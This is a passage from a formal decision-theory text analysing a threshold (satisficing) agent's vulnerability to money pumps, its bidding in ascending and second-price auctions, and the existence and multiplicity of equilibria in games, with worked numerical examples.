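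Under the axioms in the 2025 paper, the strict version implies the versions for weak preferences. This implication fails for the threshold agent, because the agent sees no improvement in a change that brings an unacceptable plan closer to the threshold but leaves it below.

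## Being led into a loss by a series of trades

An agent that stops caring about its plan partway through may lose something by accident. Someone who knows the agent's preferences could also arrange the loss by offering a series of swaps that the agent will accept. Whether this works on the threshold agent depends on what it does when it is indifferent between swapping and not swapping.

### Green's model

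Economists used to say that anyone who violates independence could be led to "make book against himself", that is, to accept deals that together leave him worse off. Green (1987), in *"Making book against oneself," the Independence Axiom, and Nonlinear Utility Theory*, worked out how much of this is true.

In the model, an agent starts with a sure amount of money or a lottery. An outsider who knows the agent's preferences can split any lottery into stages, so that part of the risk resolves first, and can offer the agent a swap at each stage. The agent accepts any swap for something it likes at least as much as what it holds. The outsider succeeds if the agent ends up with a lottery that its starting position stochastically dominates.

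Green assumes that the agent's preferences are continuous and strictly monotone, and proves four results:

- If the preferences satisfy independence, the outsider cannot succeed from any start.
- If they violate independence, the outsider can succeed from some random start.
- If they are quasi-convex, the outsider cannot succeed when the agent starts with a sure amount.
- If they are not quasi-convex, the outsider can succeed from some sure amount.

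The first result holds because an agent that satisfies independence never wants to depart from its plans. Each swap it makes is therefore at least as good, by its initial preferences, as not swapping. A lottery dominated by the one it started with would be worse, so the swaps cannot lead there.

The disappointment-averse agent from the discussion of plans illustrates the second. Suppose it has a 25% chance of 3,000, which it values at 429. The outsider offers to replace the 3,000, if the agent wins it, with an 80% chance of 4,000. That would give the agent a 20% chance of 4,000 overall, which it values at 444, so it accepts. If the 25% event then happens, the agent holds an 80% chance of 4,000, now worth 2,667 to it, and swaps this for a sure 2,700. It has gone from a 25% chance of 3,000 to a 25% chance of 2,700. The outsider gains 300 a quarter of the time and otherwise breaks even.

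The general proof has the same structure. The outsider uses the agent's violation of independence to sell it a change to one branch of its lottery, then reverses the change once that branch occurs. The outsider can be sure of never losing only if it can see how the starting lottery turns out.

For the fourth result, suppose an agent values a coin toss between two lotteries at 7 but each lottery at 6, which violates quasi-convexity. The agent swaps a sure 7 for the coin toss. Once the coin lands, the agent swaps whichever lottery it holds for a sure 6.

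Quasi-convexity prevents this. If the agent accepts a lottery in place of a sure amount w, at least one branch of that lottery must be as good as w. Any swap on that branch leaves it at least as good as w, and the same reasoning applies at every later stage. The agent therefore has some chance of ending up with a lottery at least as good as w. By strict monotonicity, this lottery must offer a chance of more than w, so w does not dominate the final result.

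Green's proof does not address the case where the last lottery on that branch is w itself and other branches end in losses. Ruling this out again requires continuity and strict monotonicity. Suppose a mixture of w and some worse lottery F were as good as w. If F is improved slightly, so that it is still worse than w, the new mixture dominates the old one and must be better than w. The new mixture is then better than both its parts, which violates quasi-convexity.

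Green concludes that these results are a strong argument for quasi-convexity but only "a qualified bolstering" of the argument for independence, because an agent may never face the random starts that make it vulnerable.

### Losing by accepting ties

The threshold agent's preferences are quasi-convex but not strictly monotone, and Green's protection for sure amounts fails for this agent. Let utility equal money, with a threshold of 5.

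1. The agent has a sure 5. The outsider offers a fair coin toss between 10 and 0, which also has an expected value of 5. This is a tie, so the agent accepts.
2. If the coin lands heads, the agent holds 10. The outsider offers a sure 5, which is another tie, so the agent accepts again.
3. If the coin lands tails, the agent is left with 0.

The agent ends up with an even chance of 5 or 0. This gamble has an expected value of 2.5, and the sure 5 dominates it. The outsider takes in 5 and pays out either 5 or nothing.

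The proof fails at the step that needs strict monotonicity. Changing the 0 in the coin toss to 1 raises the toss's expected value to 5.5, but the threshold agent is still indifferent between the toss and the sure 5.

The outsider can make the loss much larger by offering another fair coin toss between 10 and 0 in exchange for the 10 each time the agent wins it. If the agent wins ten tosses in a row, the outsider swaps the last 10 for a 5. Overall, the agent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending up with 5 and otherwise gets nothing.

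If the agent starts with a sure 9, the outsider doesn't need a coin, because the agent will swap the 9 directly for a 5. But the agent doesn't regard that swap as a loss. The coin toss is worse for the agent in a stronger sense, because it ranks the final lottery below the sure 5 it started with. The same drift between tied options can spoil the agent's own plans, but here the outsider profits from it.

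Could the agent protect itself by refusing any swap for a lottery that its current holding dominates? It would then keep the 10 in the example above. But the outsider can get around this rule with an extra trade:

1. The agent swaps a sure 5 for a fair coin toss between 8 and 2.
2. If it wins the 8, it swaps this for a coin toss between 10 and 0. The 8 does not dominate the toss, which might pay 10.
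3. Before that coin lands, it swaps the toss for a sure 5. The toss does not dominate the 5, since it might pay 0.

The agent ends up with an even chance of 5 or 2, which the original sure 5 dominates. To avoid this, the agent would have to compare the whole lottery it is heading for with the one it started from, rather than checking one swap at a time.

### Accepting only improvements

Suppose the agent accepts only swaps that it strictly prefers. Each swap then replaces a holding whose expected utility is below 5 with one whose expected utility is at least 5. If the agent reaches a swap with probability π, the expected utility of its whole position rises by π times the difference between the two. Splitting a lottery into stages does not change its expected utility, so the agent's expected utility never falls below its initial value.

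A dominated lottery always has lower expected utility than the lottery that dominates it, so no sequence of strictly preferred swaps can lead an agent to a lottery dominated by the one it started with. This guarantee is stronger than the one Green's theorem gives for quasi-convex agents, which applies only when the agent starts with a sure outcome. It also means that a risk-neutral outsider would lose money on average by offering such swaps.

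The disappointment-averse agent has the opposite weakness. It can't be led into a loss if it starts with a sure outcome, even if it accepts swaps it is indifferent to, but in the example with the 25% chance it strictly preferred both swaps.

| Agent | Sure start, accepts ties | Random start, accepts ties | Any start, refuses ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Disappointment-averse agent | Safe | Can lose | Can lose |
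| Threshold agent | Can lose | Can lose | Safe |

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a formal article on agents that cannot compare all their options, calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. A threshold agent that refuses ties is unexploitable but not opportunistic. For example, it refuses to trade a sure 6 for a sure 9.

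### Why a sweetener does not help

A money pump usually needs only one trade that the agent strictly prefers, and the agent can be indifferent to the others. In a strict money pump, the agent strictly prefers every trade. For most preferences the difference hardly matters, because the outsider can add a penny to the offer whenever the agent is indifferent.

The threshold agent is vulnerable to the ordinary kind. Suppose it starts with an even chance of 6 or 1, worth 3.5. The outsider offers to raise the 6 to 10 for a fee of 0.5, payable however the coin lands. The new lottery pays 9.5 or 0.5 and is worth exactly 5, so the agent strictly prefers it. If the agent wins the 9.5, the outsider offers to swap it for 5.5. The agent is indifferent, and if it accepts, it ends up with the 6 it would have won without trading, minus the fee.

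The threshold agent ranks nothing above a holding that is already acceptable, so no sweetener can turn its tie between 5.5 and 9.5 into a strict preference. Raising 5.5 to 5.51, or even to 1,000, leaves it tied with 9.5. If the agent's preferences were continuous and strictly monotone, and it found 5.5 as good as 9.5, it would strictly prefer 5.51 to 9.5.

If the agent's holding is unacceptable, a sweetener works only if it makes the offer acceptable. An agent with a sure 2 is indifferent to swapping it for a sure 1. To make the agent want the swap, the outsider has to add at least 4. The agent then has at least 5 instead of 2, so the outsider loses money on the trade.

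Sweeteners do work if the agent breaks ties by a second criterion. Suppose an agent ranks lotteries first by whether they are acceptable and then by how small their expected side effect is, and it starts with a sure 5 with a side effect of 1. It strictly prefers a coin toss between 10 and 0 with a side effect of 0.9. If it wins the 10, it strictly prefers to swap it for a 5 with a side effect of 0.8. These trades leave it with an even chance of 5 or 0, which it ranks below its starting position because the expected utility is only 2.5. Refusing to trade between tied options would not prevent this loss, because the agent strictly prefers each trade.

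### Gustafsson's argument for independence

In *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, Mongin (2012) notes that the classic money-pump argument applies only to cycles of strict preference, which excludes cycles containing ties. In 2010, Gustafsson extended the argument to other intransitive preferences by replacing the options with lotteries and applying a dominance principle to them. The threshold agent's preferences are transitive, but Gustafsson's case for independence uses dominance in a similar way.

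The basic pump in *Money-Pump Arguments* applies to strict reversals, where an agent prefers A to B but prefers a mixture of B and C to the same mixture of A and C. The agent starts with the B mixture and knows that the outsider will offer to swap B for A if the chance event leads to B. It foresees that it would accept, which would in effect give it the A mixture. To avoid this, it pays the outsider a small fee at the start not to make the offer. But it could have kept the B mixture for free by refusing every offer.

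This pump requires three levels of preference, because the agent must rank the B mixture above the same mixture minus the fee, and rank that above the A mixture. The threshold agent has only two levels, and mixing also never reverses its strict preferences. For the same reason, it avoids the book's separate pump against the preferences in Allais's problems.

Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, acknowledges that the basic argument does not work when mixing turns a strict preference into a tie, and constructs an agent with a thick indifference set to show that such preferences are possible. Each outcome is good, cancelling or neutral, and the agent scores a lottery by the chance of a good outcome minus the chance of a cancelling one, or by 0 if the difference is negative. All lotteries with at least as much chance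 of a cancelling outcome as of a good one therefore tie. Gustafsson calls the theory implausible and uses it only as a counterexample, but its agent has the same protection as the threshold agent. If good, cancelling and neutral outcomes have utilities of 1, −1 and 0, the agent's score never falls as expected utility rises, so every swap it strictly prefers raises expected utility.

To deal with ties, the book adds assumptions that turn them into strict reversals. They concern "sourings", where a souring of an option is the same option made certainly worse in some respect that the agent cares about, such as by a fee. The threshold agent violates all three:

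| Assumption | Where the threshold agent violates it |
|---|---|
| If X is better than Y, some souring of X is worse than X but still better than Y | Every strict preference, since this takes three levels |
| Any souring of X is worse than X | A sure 9 ties with a sure 10 |
| If a souring is worse than X, it stays worse when both are mixed with the same lottery in the same proportion | A sure 4 is worse than a sure 10, but mixed half-and-half with another sure 10 they are worth 7 and 10, which tie |

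For example, the agent prefers a sure 10 to a sure 0, but is indifferent between them once each is mixed half-and-half with another sure 10. Following Gustafsson's argument, we would sour the original 10 to, say, 9 and conclude that its mixture (expected value 9.5) is now worse than the one containing the 0 (expected value 5), which would be a strict reversal. But the threshold agent finds all these mixtures equally good.

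The book also warns that an agent whose indifference survives sourings is open to a variant of the book's pump against incomplete preferences. That pump requires an option A, a souring of A and a further souring, each strictly worse than the last, and an option B that the agent ranks neither above nor below any of them. The threshold agent cannot have such preferences, because if it is indifferent between A and B, and between B and a soured A, it is also indifferent between A and the soured A.

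Pumps of this kind fail against the agent for a more general reason. *Money-Pump Arguments* treats preferences as irrational if, in some possible situation, they force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality, such as not paying for what it could have kept for free. The threshold agent can always do what the maximiser with the same utilities would do. The maximiser shares all of the agent's strict preferences, so the agent would not prefer a different plan at any node. Its preferences therefore never force it to take a loss, although they permit it to.

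So the case against the threshold agent rests on the dominance assumptions, which the agent violates before anyone offers it a trade. Gustafsson defends these assumptions as acceptable even to people who dislike risk, and points out that Lara Buchak, a philosopher who defends the preferences in Allais's problems, accepts an even stronger principle. This defense is little help against an agent that ignores the extra money because it already has enough. A better objection is that before the coin lands, the agent cares about the difference between 5 and 10 because it needs the 10 to make up for a possible 0, and it is odd for the agent to stop caring once the coin has landed.

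### Is it irrational to accept a harmful tie?

Gustafsson remarks that there is nothing irrational about freely losing money if you don't prefer having more. This seems to apply to the agent that swaps a 9 for a 5, but it does not apply to the agent that turns a sure 5 into an even chance of 5 or 0, because that agent prefers the sure 5.

The agent's current preferences permit giving up the 10 for a 5 after the coin lands heads. Gustafsson argues that if a sequence of choices is irrational, but the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, at least one choice in the sequence must be irrational. According to the book, the irrational choice in cases like this one is the first, accepting the coin toss. That choice could lead to something worse than the sure 5 and could not lead to anything the agent ranks higher, so a cautious agent would refuse it.

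An agent that knows it will keep the 10 might object that it doesn't need to be cautious. Gustafsson replies that the argument doesn't depend on what the agent expects to do, and that ruling out the later swap because of an earlier one would make the choice depend on parts of the decision tree that the agent can no longer reach. This reply should convince only someone who already accepts consequentialism. An agent that keeps to its plan when its options are tied has slightly relaxed consequentialism, and can safely accept the coin toss.

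However, the agent's preferences don't compel it to accept either swap. Gustafsson calls a pump like this "non-forcing" and considers it a poor way to exploit the agent, who might decline a later offer and leave the exploiter with an ordinary trade. But in the coin example, the ordinary trade costs the outsider nothing on average, because the toss is worth exactly the 5 that the agent gives up for it. If the agent accepts the toss and then decides at random whether to swap the 10, the outsider pays out 3.75 on average and keeps 1.25, so the scheme is profitable with enough such agents.

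Green suggests that people who lost money this way would regret it, and that if preferences are learned, those preferences would presumably disappear. The threshold agent could learn only to keep what it has when it is indifferent to a swap, and would not have to start caring about the difference between a sure 6 and a sure 9.

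## Bidding in an auction

An ascending auction also presents an agent with a series of offers, but nobody designs them to exploit the agent. The price rises, bidders drop out, and the last one left pays the price at which the final rival quit. Betweenness is central to the main theorem on such auctions. The threshold agent satisfies the theorem's condition, but it may still quit early or bid more than the object is worth.

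### Two auctions that usually give the same result

In a second-price auction, each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (Vickrey, 1961) proposed this rule as a better way to allocate resources.

Suppose an object is worth 60 to a maximiser whose utility is its surplus, which is 60 minus the price if it wins and 0 if it loses. In a Vickrey (sealed-bid, second-price) auction, it should bid exactly 60. Bidding more changes the result only when the highest rival bid is above 60, and the agent then pays more than the object is worth. Bidding less changes the result only when the highest rival bid is below 60, and the agent then misses the chance to buy the object for less than it is worth. In an ascending (English) auction, the same agent should stay in until the price reaches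 60. Von Wangenheim (2017) explains in *English versus Vickrey Auctions with Loss Averse Bidders* that the two formats are strategically equivalent in standard theory when each bidder's value is private and independent of the others'.

*Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) adds that good play is easier to see in the ascending format. In its example, a bidder values an object at $40 and the price is $30. Quitting earns nothing, and staying in until the price reaches $40 cannot lose money, so the bidder should stay. In the sealed format, the bidder has to compare bids case by case.

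### Karni and Safra's theorems

Which other agents bid their value? Karni and Safra (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency, Revelations in Auctions and the Structure of Preferences*, show that each of these properties is equivalent to maximising expected utility:

- The agent bids in a dynamically consistent way in ascending auctions.
- Its optimal bids are the same in ascending and second-price auctions.
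- It bids the object's value in second-price auctions.

A fourth result, which requires weaker assumptions, is that the optimal bid in an ascending auction equals the object's value if and only if the agent's preferences are both quasi-concave and quasi-convex. *Equilibrium Bidding without the Independence Axiom* (Grimm and Schmidt, 2000) proves graphically that independence is necessary and sufficient for sealed second-price bids to reveal values.

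A companion paper, *Ascending Bid Auctions with Behaviorally Consistent Bidders* (Karni and Safra, 1988), describes a setting of this kind. Preferences are complete, transitive, continuous, strictly monotone and smooth, and bidders reduce compound lotteries to simple ones. The object for sale is a lottery ticket, and its value to a bidder is the price at which the bidder is indifferent between buying it and not trading.

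The ticket's riskiness matters. If the ticket paid 60 for certain, bidding 60 would do at least as well as any other bid whatever the rivals did, so every strictly monotone agent could safely bid 60.

The disappointment-averse agent from the discussion of plans shows how the formats differ when the object is risky. Suppose the object is an 80% chance of 4,000, which this agent values at 2,667, and the only rival will bid either 1,000 or 2,800 with equal probability. By the formula for disappointment aversion, bidding 2,667 gives the agent a lottery it values at 625, while bidding above 2,800, so that it always wins, gives it a lottery it values at 767. It therefore bids more than the object is worth to it. Because the agent has a good chance of getting the object for 1,000, ending up with nothing is already a disappointment and counts double, which makes overpaying more attractive.

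In the ascending auction, the agent would start with the same plan. But if the rival stays in past 1,000, the agent learns that winning will cost 2,800. Buying the ticket at that price is worth −133 to the agent, so it would rather not trade, and it drops out at 2,667. Its bid still ends up at the ticket's value, even though all three properties on the list fail.

Karni and Safra handle such reversals by treating the bidder at each price as a separate player. Each player decides only whether to stay in at that price and correctly predicts what the later ones will do. The proof that bidding then stops at the value has two steps:

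1. If the price has reached the value, staying in leads to a mixture of no trade and purchases that are no better than no trade. By quasi-convexity, the mixture is no better either, so the bidder can leave.
2. If the price is below the value and the bidder will leave once it gets there, staying in leads to a mixture of no trade and purchases that are at least as good. By quasi-concavity, the mixture is at least as good as no trade, so the bidder can stay.

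The paper states the theorem for strict betweenness, but these steps use only the weak conditions, which the threshold agent satisfies.

### A bidder that requires an expected surplus of 10

Suppose the object is again worth 60 and a threshold agent requires an expected surplus of at least 10. Not trading yields a surplus of 0, which is unacceptable. Buying the object for 50 or less is acceptable. Buying it for more than 50, whether for 51 or 1,000, is unacceptable, so the agent is indifferent between that and not trading. Every price above 50 therefore fits Karni and Safra's definition of the value, whereas only one price would fit under strict monotonicity. From here on, "value" means 60, the most that a maximiser with the same utilities would pay.

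Suppose the highest rival bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. In a second-price auction, a bid of b wins against every rival bid r below b and earns 60 − r each time. Adding these up gives an expected surplus of

(60b − b²/2)/100.

| Bid | Expected surplus | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 | unacceptable |
| 20 | 10 | acceptable |
| 40 | 16 | acceptable |
| 60 | 18 | acceptable |
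| 80 | 16 | acceptable |
| 100 | 10 | acceptable |

Every bid from 20 to 100 is acceptable. Bidding 60 is acceptable whenever any bid is, because the agent shares all its strict preferences with the maximiser. But the agent has no reason to choose 60 over 25 or 95. If the agent required more than 18, no bid would be acceptable and it would not care what it bid.

The consequence for the third equivalence depends on how we read "bids the object's value". If 60 only has to be one of the optimal bids, the threshold agent meets the condition without maximising expected utility, so the equivalence fails without Karni and Safra's background assumptions. If 60 has to be the only optimal bid, the agent fails the condition, as the theorem implies for agents that violate independence.

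Bidding the value does have the advantage that this agent needs no knowledge of its rivals. Suppose the highest rival bid is 0 with probability 0.1 and 55 otherwise. Bidding 60 gives an expected surplus of 10.5, but bidding 50 gives only 6. Now suppose the highest rival bid is 0 with probability 0.2 and 65 otherwise. Bidding 60 gives 12 and bidding 70 gives 8. For any bid other than 60, some distribution like these makes 60 acceptable and the other bid unacceptable.

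### The same bidder as the price rises

Now put the agent in an ascending auction and let it apply its requirement afresh at each price, counting only the surplus it can still expect. If a rival is still in at price y, the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere between y and 100. Planning to stop at b is then worth

[60(b − y) − (b² − y²)/2]/(100 − y).

For prices up to 20, this is at least 10 exactly when (b − 60)² ≤ (20 − y)(80 − y), so the acceptable stopping points form a range centred on 60. The range shrinks as the price rises:

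| Current price | Acceptable stopping points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 to 100 |
| 10 | 33.5 to 86.5 |
| 15 | 42 to 78 |
| 19 | 52.2 to 67.8 |
| 20 | 60 only |
| above 20 | none |

Suppose the agent initially plans to stop at 25, which is acceptable at the start. At a price of 10, that plan is worth only 7.1, while stopping at 60 is worth 13.9, so the agent strictly prefers to deviate upward from its plan. Its bidding is therefore dynamically inconsistent, even though its preferences are quasi-concave and quasi-convex.

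Once the price passes 20, even the best plan is worth less than 10, and the agent becomes indifferent among all stopping points. It might quit immediately or keep bidding up to 100 for an object worth 60.

In this example, the indifference does no harm by the agent's initial standard, because every stopping point from 20 to 100 was acceptable at the start. But this depends on the numbers chosen. If the agent required 15 instead, the acceptable bids at the start would run from about 35.5 to 84.5, but it would become indifferent at a price of about 7.3. Quitting at 8 would then be harmful drift, because the auction would be worth only 4.5 when judged from the start.

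If the agent keeps to its plan unless another is strictly better, and has the original requirement of 10, it will have abandoned every plan except stopping at 60 by the time the price reaches 20. Above 20 it is indifferent, so it keeps that plan and bids like a maximiser.

The same thing happens with other positive requirements if some bid is acceptable at the start, the price rises smoothly and the highest rival bid has a continuous distribution without gaps. The best surplus still available falls to 0 as the price approaches 60, so at some last price it exactly equals the requirement, and only stopping at 60 is acceptable. This result requires the agent to keep checking as the price rises. If it reconsiders only at every third unit of price, its last useful check is at 18, when any stopping point from about 49 to 71 is acceptable.

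Karni and Safra treat each price as a separate player, which gives a much weaker prediction. With small price steps, every stopping point passes their test for this agent, including value bidding and leaving at the start. If the bidder will leave at the next price, staying in for one more step brings only a small chance of winning. In steps of 1 from a price of 0, for instance, it adds at most about 0.6 to the expected surplus. Staying and leaving are then both unacceptable, so the player at each price is content to leave. The agent can get stuck this way, as it can when it improves a plan one node at a time.

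### What the seller can expect

With one rival bidding uniformly between 0 and 100, the seller in the second-price auction receives the lower of the two bids, which averages b − b²/200 when the agent bids b. The seller's expected revenue is 18 if the agent bids 20, 42 if it bids 60, and 50 if it bids 100. All three bids are acceptable to the agent, so expected revenue could be anywhere between 18 and 50 given the agent's preferences alone. A tie-breaking rule narrows this range; if the agent picks uniformly among its acceptable bids, expected revenue is about 39.

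The ascending auction gives the same range if the agent picks an arbitrary stopping point once the price passes 20. If the agent keeps to its plan whenever it is indifferent, expected revenue is 42, the same as with a maximiser.

The winner is also uncertain. Karni and Safra note that when all bidders satisfy betweenness and follow the value-revealing strategy, the bidder who values the object most wins. Suppose the rival bids its own value. If the threshold agent bids 20, then in 40% of cases the rival wins with a value between 20 and 60. If the agent bids 100, then in 40% of cases it beats a rival who values the object at more than 60.

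For other bidders who violate expected utility, theorists can often predict which auction format earns the seller more. Von Wangenheim finds that the second-price auction earns more than the ascending one when bidders are loss averse about the object and their expectations adjust during the auction. Neilson (1994) reaches a similar result for risky prizes in *2nd Price Auctions without Expected Utility*. It holds when preferences satisfy betweenness and indifference lines flatten towards better lotteries, which is the opposite of the Allais pattern.

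In a descending auction, the price starts high and falls until somebody accepts it, so a bidder has to decide when to stop waiting. Karni (1988), in *On the equivalence between descending bid auctions and first price sealed bid*, shows that a bidder maximises expected utility if and only if they bid the same price in this format as in a sealed auction where winners pay their own bids.

In *First-price auctions, Dutch auctions, and buy-it-now prices with Allais paradox bidders*, Nakajima (2011) describes a bidder who prefers a 40% chance of winning at $400 to a 50% chance of winning at $500. Once the price in a descending auction has fallen to $500, the bidder can win at $500 for sure or wait for an 80% chance of winning at $400. The bidder now prefers the sure win and stops the auction early. Nakajima proves that descending auctions therefore earn systematically more than first-price auctions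 from bidders with Allais preferences.

A threshold agent might stop earlier or later than it planned. Suppose the object is worth 800 to the agent, which requires an expected surplus of 155. At the start, waiting for $400 is worth 160 and stopping at $500 is worth 150, so the agent plans to wait. When the price reaches $500, waiting is worth 320 and stopping is worth 300. Both are now acceptable, so it might stop early, which benefits the seller. If the object is instead worth 1,000 and the requirement is 245, the agent plans to stop at $500, because stopping there is worth 250 and waiting is worth 240. When the price reaches $500, it is again indifferent and might wait, so the seller could get less or fail to sell to it.

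### Asking the agent what a lottery is worth

Experimenters use a similar procedure to find out how much people value lotteries. In the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, the owner of a lottery names a minimum selling price and the experimenter draws an offer at random. The owner sells at the offered price if it is at least the stated minimum, and otherwise keeps the lottery. A maximiser does best by naming the lottery's true value, for the same reason that it bids its value in a second-price auction.

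Karni and Safra (1987), in *'Preference Reversal' and the Observability of Preferences by Experimental Methods*, prove that experiments of this kind can elicit the sure amount that a person finds as good as a lottery only if the person's preferences are linear in the probabilities. Keller, Segal and Wang (1993), in *The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism and generalized utility theories*, test whether people's answers are better explained by preferences that are not linear in the probabilities or by a failure to reduce compound lotteries to simple ones. Their data fit the second explanation better.

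The threshold agent reduces compound lotteries, but the price it names can still be uninformative. Suppose it owns a lottery worth 6, its threshold is 5, and offers are uniformly distributed between 0 and 10. Naming a price s gives it an expected utility of 5 + 0.6s − s²/20. This is 5 at s = 0, peaks at 6.8 when s = 6, and is 6 at s = 10. Every price from 0 to 10 meets the threshold, so the agent's choice depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

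## Mixed strategies in games

A bidder in an auction can treat its rivals' bids as random numbers. In most games, though, the other players are also trying to predict what the agent will do. The standard solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which each player has a strategy and nobody can do better by changing only their own. A strategy can be mixed, meaning the player uses a random device to choose the action.

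Suppose two players, Row and Column, each pick A or B. Row wins $6 from Column if both pick A, $3 if both pick B, and nothing if they differ. No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium, because Column wants to switch when the picks match and Row wants to switch when they don't. But if both players maximise expected money and each picks A with probability 1/3, Row expects $6 × 1/3 = $2 from A and $3 × 2/3 = $2 from B, and Column expects to lose $2 either way. Each player is indifferent between A and B and so is willing to mix, which makes this an equilibrium.

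The step from "indifferent between A and B" to "willing to mix them" is automatic for a maximiser. Other players might refuse.

### Players who dislike mixing

Crawford (1990), in *Equilibrium without Independence*, shows that a game of this form can have no equilibrium. Suppose Row's preferences are strictly quasi-convex, so that any proper mixture of two different lotteries is worse than the better one. Even when A and B tie, Row would rather pick one than toss a coin. Row therefore always plays a definite action, Column's best reply to a definite action is also definite, and no such pair is stable. (If both prizes were $6, there would be an exception. When each player picks A half the time, neither can change anyone's chances, so Row has no reason to dislike mixing.)

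An experiment that Crawford cites found evidence of such preferences. In it, 45% of people's rankings of two lotteries and a mixture of them were inconsistent with expected utility, and 41% of those inconsistent rankings suggested a dislike of mixing.

Crawford's remedy lets players be more certain about their own choices than their opponents are. Row picks A or B without randomizing, and Column doesn't know which. In an "equilibrium in beliefs", each player's belief about the other is a probability distribution over the other's best replies, so Row's belief about Column must make Row indifferent between A and B.

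Crawford proves that every finite game has an equilibrium in beliefs if the players' preferences are continuous. The proof modifies each player's preferences so that if several lotteries are at least as good as some level, all their mixtures are too. A Nash equilibrium of the modified game is an equilibrium in beliefs of the original one.

If preferences are already quasi-concave, the replacement changes nothing and the two kinds of equilibrium coincide. They also coincide for threshold agents, because the equivalence only requires that any mixture of best replies is a best reply. But Crawford's existence theorem assumes continuous preferences, which threshold agents don't have.

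### Reply sets that jump

The standard proof that a Nash equilibrium exists applies a fixed-point theorem to the players' sets of best replies. Each set must be non-empty and convex. Also, if a sequence of strategies and a sequence of best replies to them both converge, the limit of the replies must be a best reply to the limit of the strategies. Quasi-concavity makes the sets convex, and continuity ensures that the limit condition holds. Players who satisfy all of Dekel's axioms have both properties, so they always have an equilibrium.

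A threshold agent's reply sets are convex, because mixtures of acceptable strategies are acceptable, but they can change abruptly with a small change in another player's strategy. Suppose an agent with a threshold of 5 can run a project or do nothing. The project is worth 10 if a partner lends the agent equipment and 0 otherwise, and doing nothing is worth 0.

| Chance that the partner lends | Value of the project | Best replies |
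|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4 | any mixture |
| 0.49 | 4.9 | any mixture |
| 0.5 | 5 | run the project for certain |
| 0.6 | 6 | run it with probability at least 0.83 |
| 1 | 10 | run it with probability at least 0.5 |

The set of best replies shrinks from every mixture to a single action when the best attainable value just reaches the threshold, so doing nothing is a best reply at every chance below 0.5 but not at 0.5. The fixed-point theorem therefore doesn't apply.

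### Borrowing the maximisers' equilibrium

Threshold agents still have an equilibrium. If each is replaced with a maximiser that has the same utilities, Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in which each player's strategy has the highest expected utility available against the others. Whenever a threshold agent strictly prefers one strategy to another, so does the maximiser, so the threshold agent prefers no other strategy to the maximiser's. The same strategies are therefore an equilibrium for the threshold agents. The proof works for any number of players, even if their thresholds differ or some of them are maximisers.

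However, it depends on the agents not breaking ties. Suppose the agent with the project breaks ties by choosing the smaller expected side effect, and that the project has a side effect of 1 while doing nothing has none. Its partner is a maximiser that gets 0 if it doesn't lend the equipment, 1 if it lends the equipment and the agent doesn't use it, and −3 if the agent does. The partner then gains from lending only if the agent runs the project with probability below 1/4.

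- If the partner lends with probability below 1/2, the project can't reach the threshold, so the agent does nothing. But then the partner should lend for certain.
- If the partner lends with some probability q of at least 1/2, the agent runs the project with probability 1/(2q), the smallest that is acceptable. This is at least 1/2, so the partner should not lend at all.

This game has no equilibrium. For the plain threshold agent, an equilibrium existed despite the jump in the reply set only because that agent's reply sets were so large.

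### Cooperation, defection and everything in between

Large reply sets also mean many equilibria. Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Maximisers have one equilibrium, in which both defect.

With a threshold of 3, all four combinations of actions are equilibria. If both players cooperate, both are satisfied, and the 5 they could get by defecting is no improvement. If both defect, a player who switched would go from 1 to 0, and both payoffs are unacceptable. If only one defects, the defector is satisfied with 5, while the other player gets 0 and could get only 1 by defecting too.

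The threshold determines which combinations survive:

| Threshold | Both cooperate | Only one defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or below | equilibrium | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| above 0, up to 1 | equilibrium | no | equilibrium |
| above 1, up to 3 | equilibrium | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| above 3, up to 5 | no | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| above 5 | equilibrium | equilibrium | equilibrium |

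Mutual defection appears in every row because it is the maximisers' equilibrium. In the last row, nobody can reach the threshold, so the players don't care what they do.

Mixed strategies add many equilibria. If the other player cooperates with probability q, defecting is worth 1 + 4q and cooperating is worth 3q. With a threshold of 3 and q below 1/2, neither is acceptable, so the agent may choose any reply. For higher q, the agent can cooperate with probability at most (4q − 2)/(1 + q). About 65% of all possible pairs of cooperation probabilities satisfy these conditions for both players.

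Both players are satisfied in only one of these equilibria. Their payoffs add up to 6 if both cooperate and to 5 or 2 otherwise, so both can average 3 only if both always cooperate. This equilibrium is also fragile. If one player cooperates only 90% of the time, the other averages 2.7 by always cooperating, and can cooperate at most 84% of the time if it is to reach 3. The first player's limit then falls to 74%, the second's to 56% and the first's to 15%, after which the second player can't reach 3 at all. With a threshold of 2.5, always cooperating would remain acceptable as long as the other player cooperated at least 5/6 of the time.

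Having so many equilibria makes it hard to predict how behaviour changes with the payoffs. If Row's win at A in the earlier game rises in value from 6 to 7.5 while Column's loss stays at 6, maximisers in Row's position keep the same mixture, and those in Column's position pick A with probability 2/7 instead of 1/3. Crawford shows that qualitative predictions of this kind also hold for players with smooth preferences that satisfy betweenness.

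They don't carry over to threshold agents. Suppose Row requires an expected win of at least 2 and Column an expected loss of at most 2. At the original payoffs, if Row picks A with probability p and Column with probability q, Row's expected win is

6pq + 3(1 − p)(1 − q) = 2 + (3p − 1)(3q − 1).

Each player can guarantee an acceptable result by picking A with probability 1/3, so in equilibrium both must be satisfied and the expected win must be exactly 2. This happens whenever at least one player picks A with probability 1/3. For example, Row could always pick A, as long as Column picks it a third of the time. If the value of Row's win at A rises to 7.5, all of these equilibria remain, so neither player has to change strategy.

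### Satisfaction equilibria

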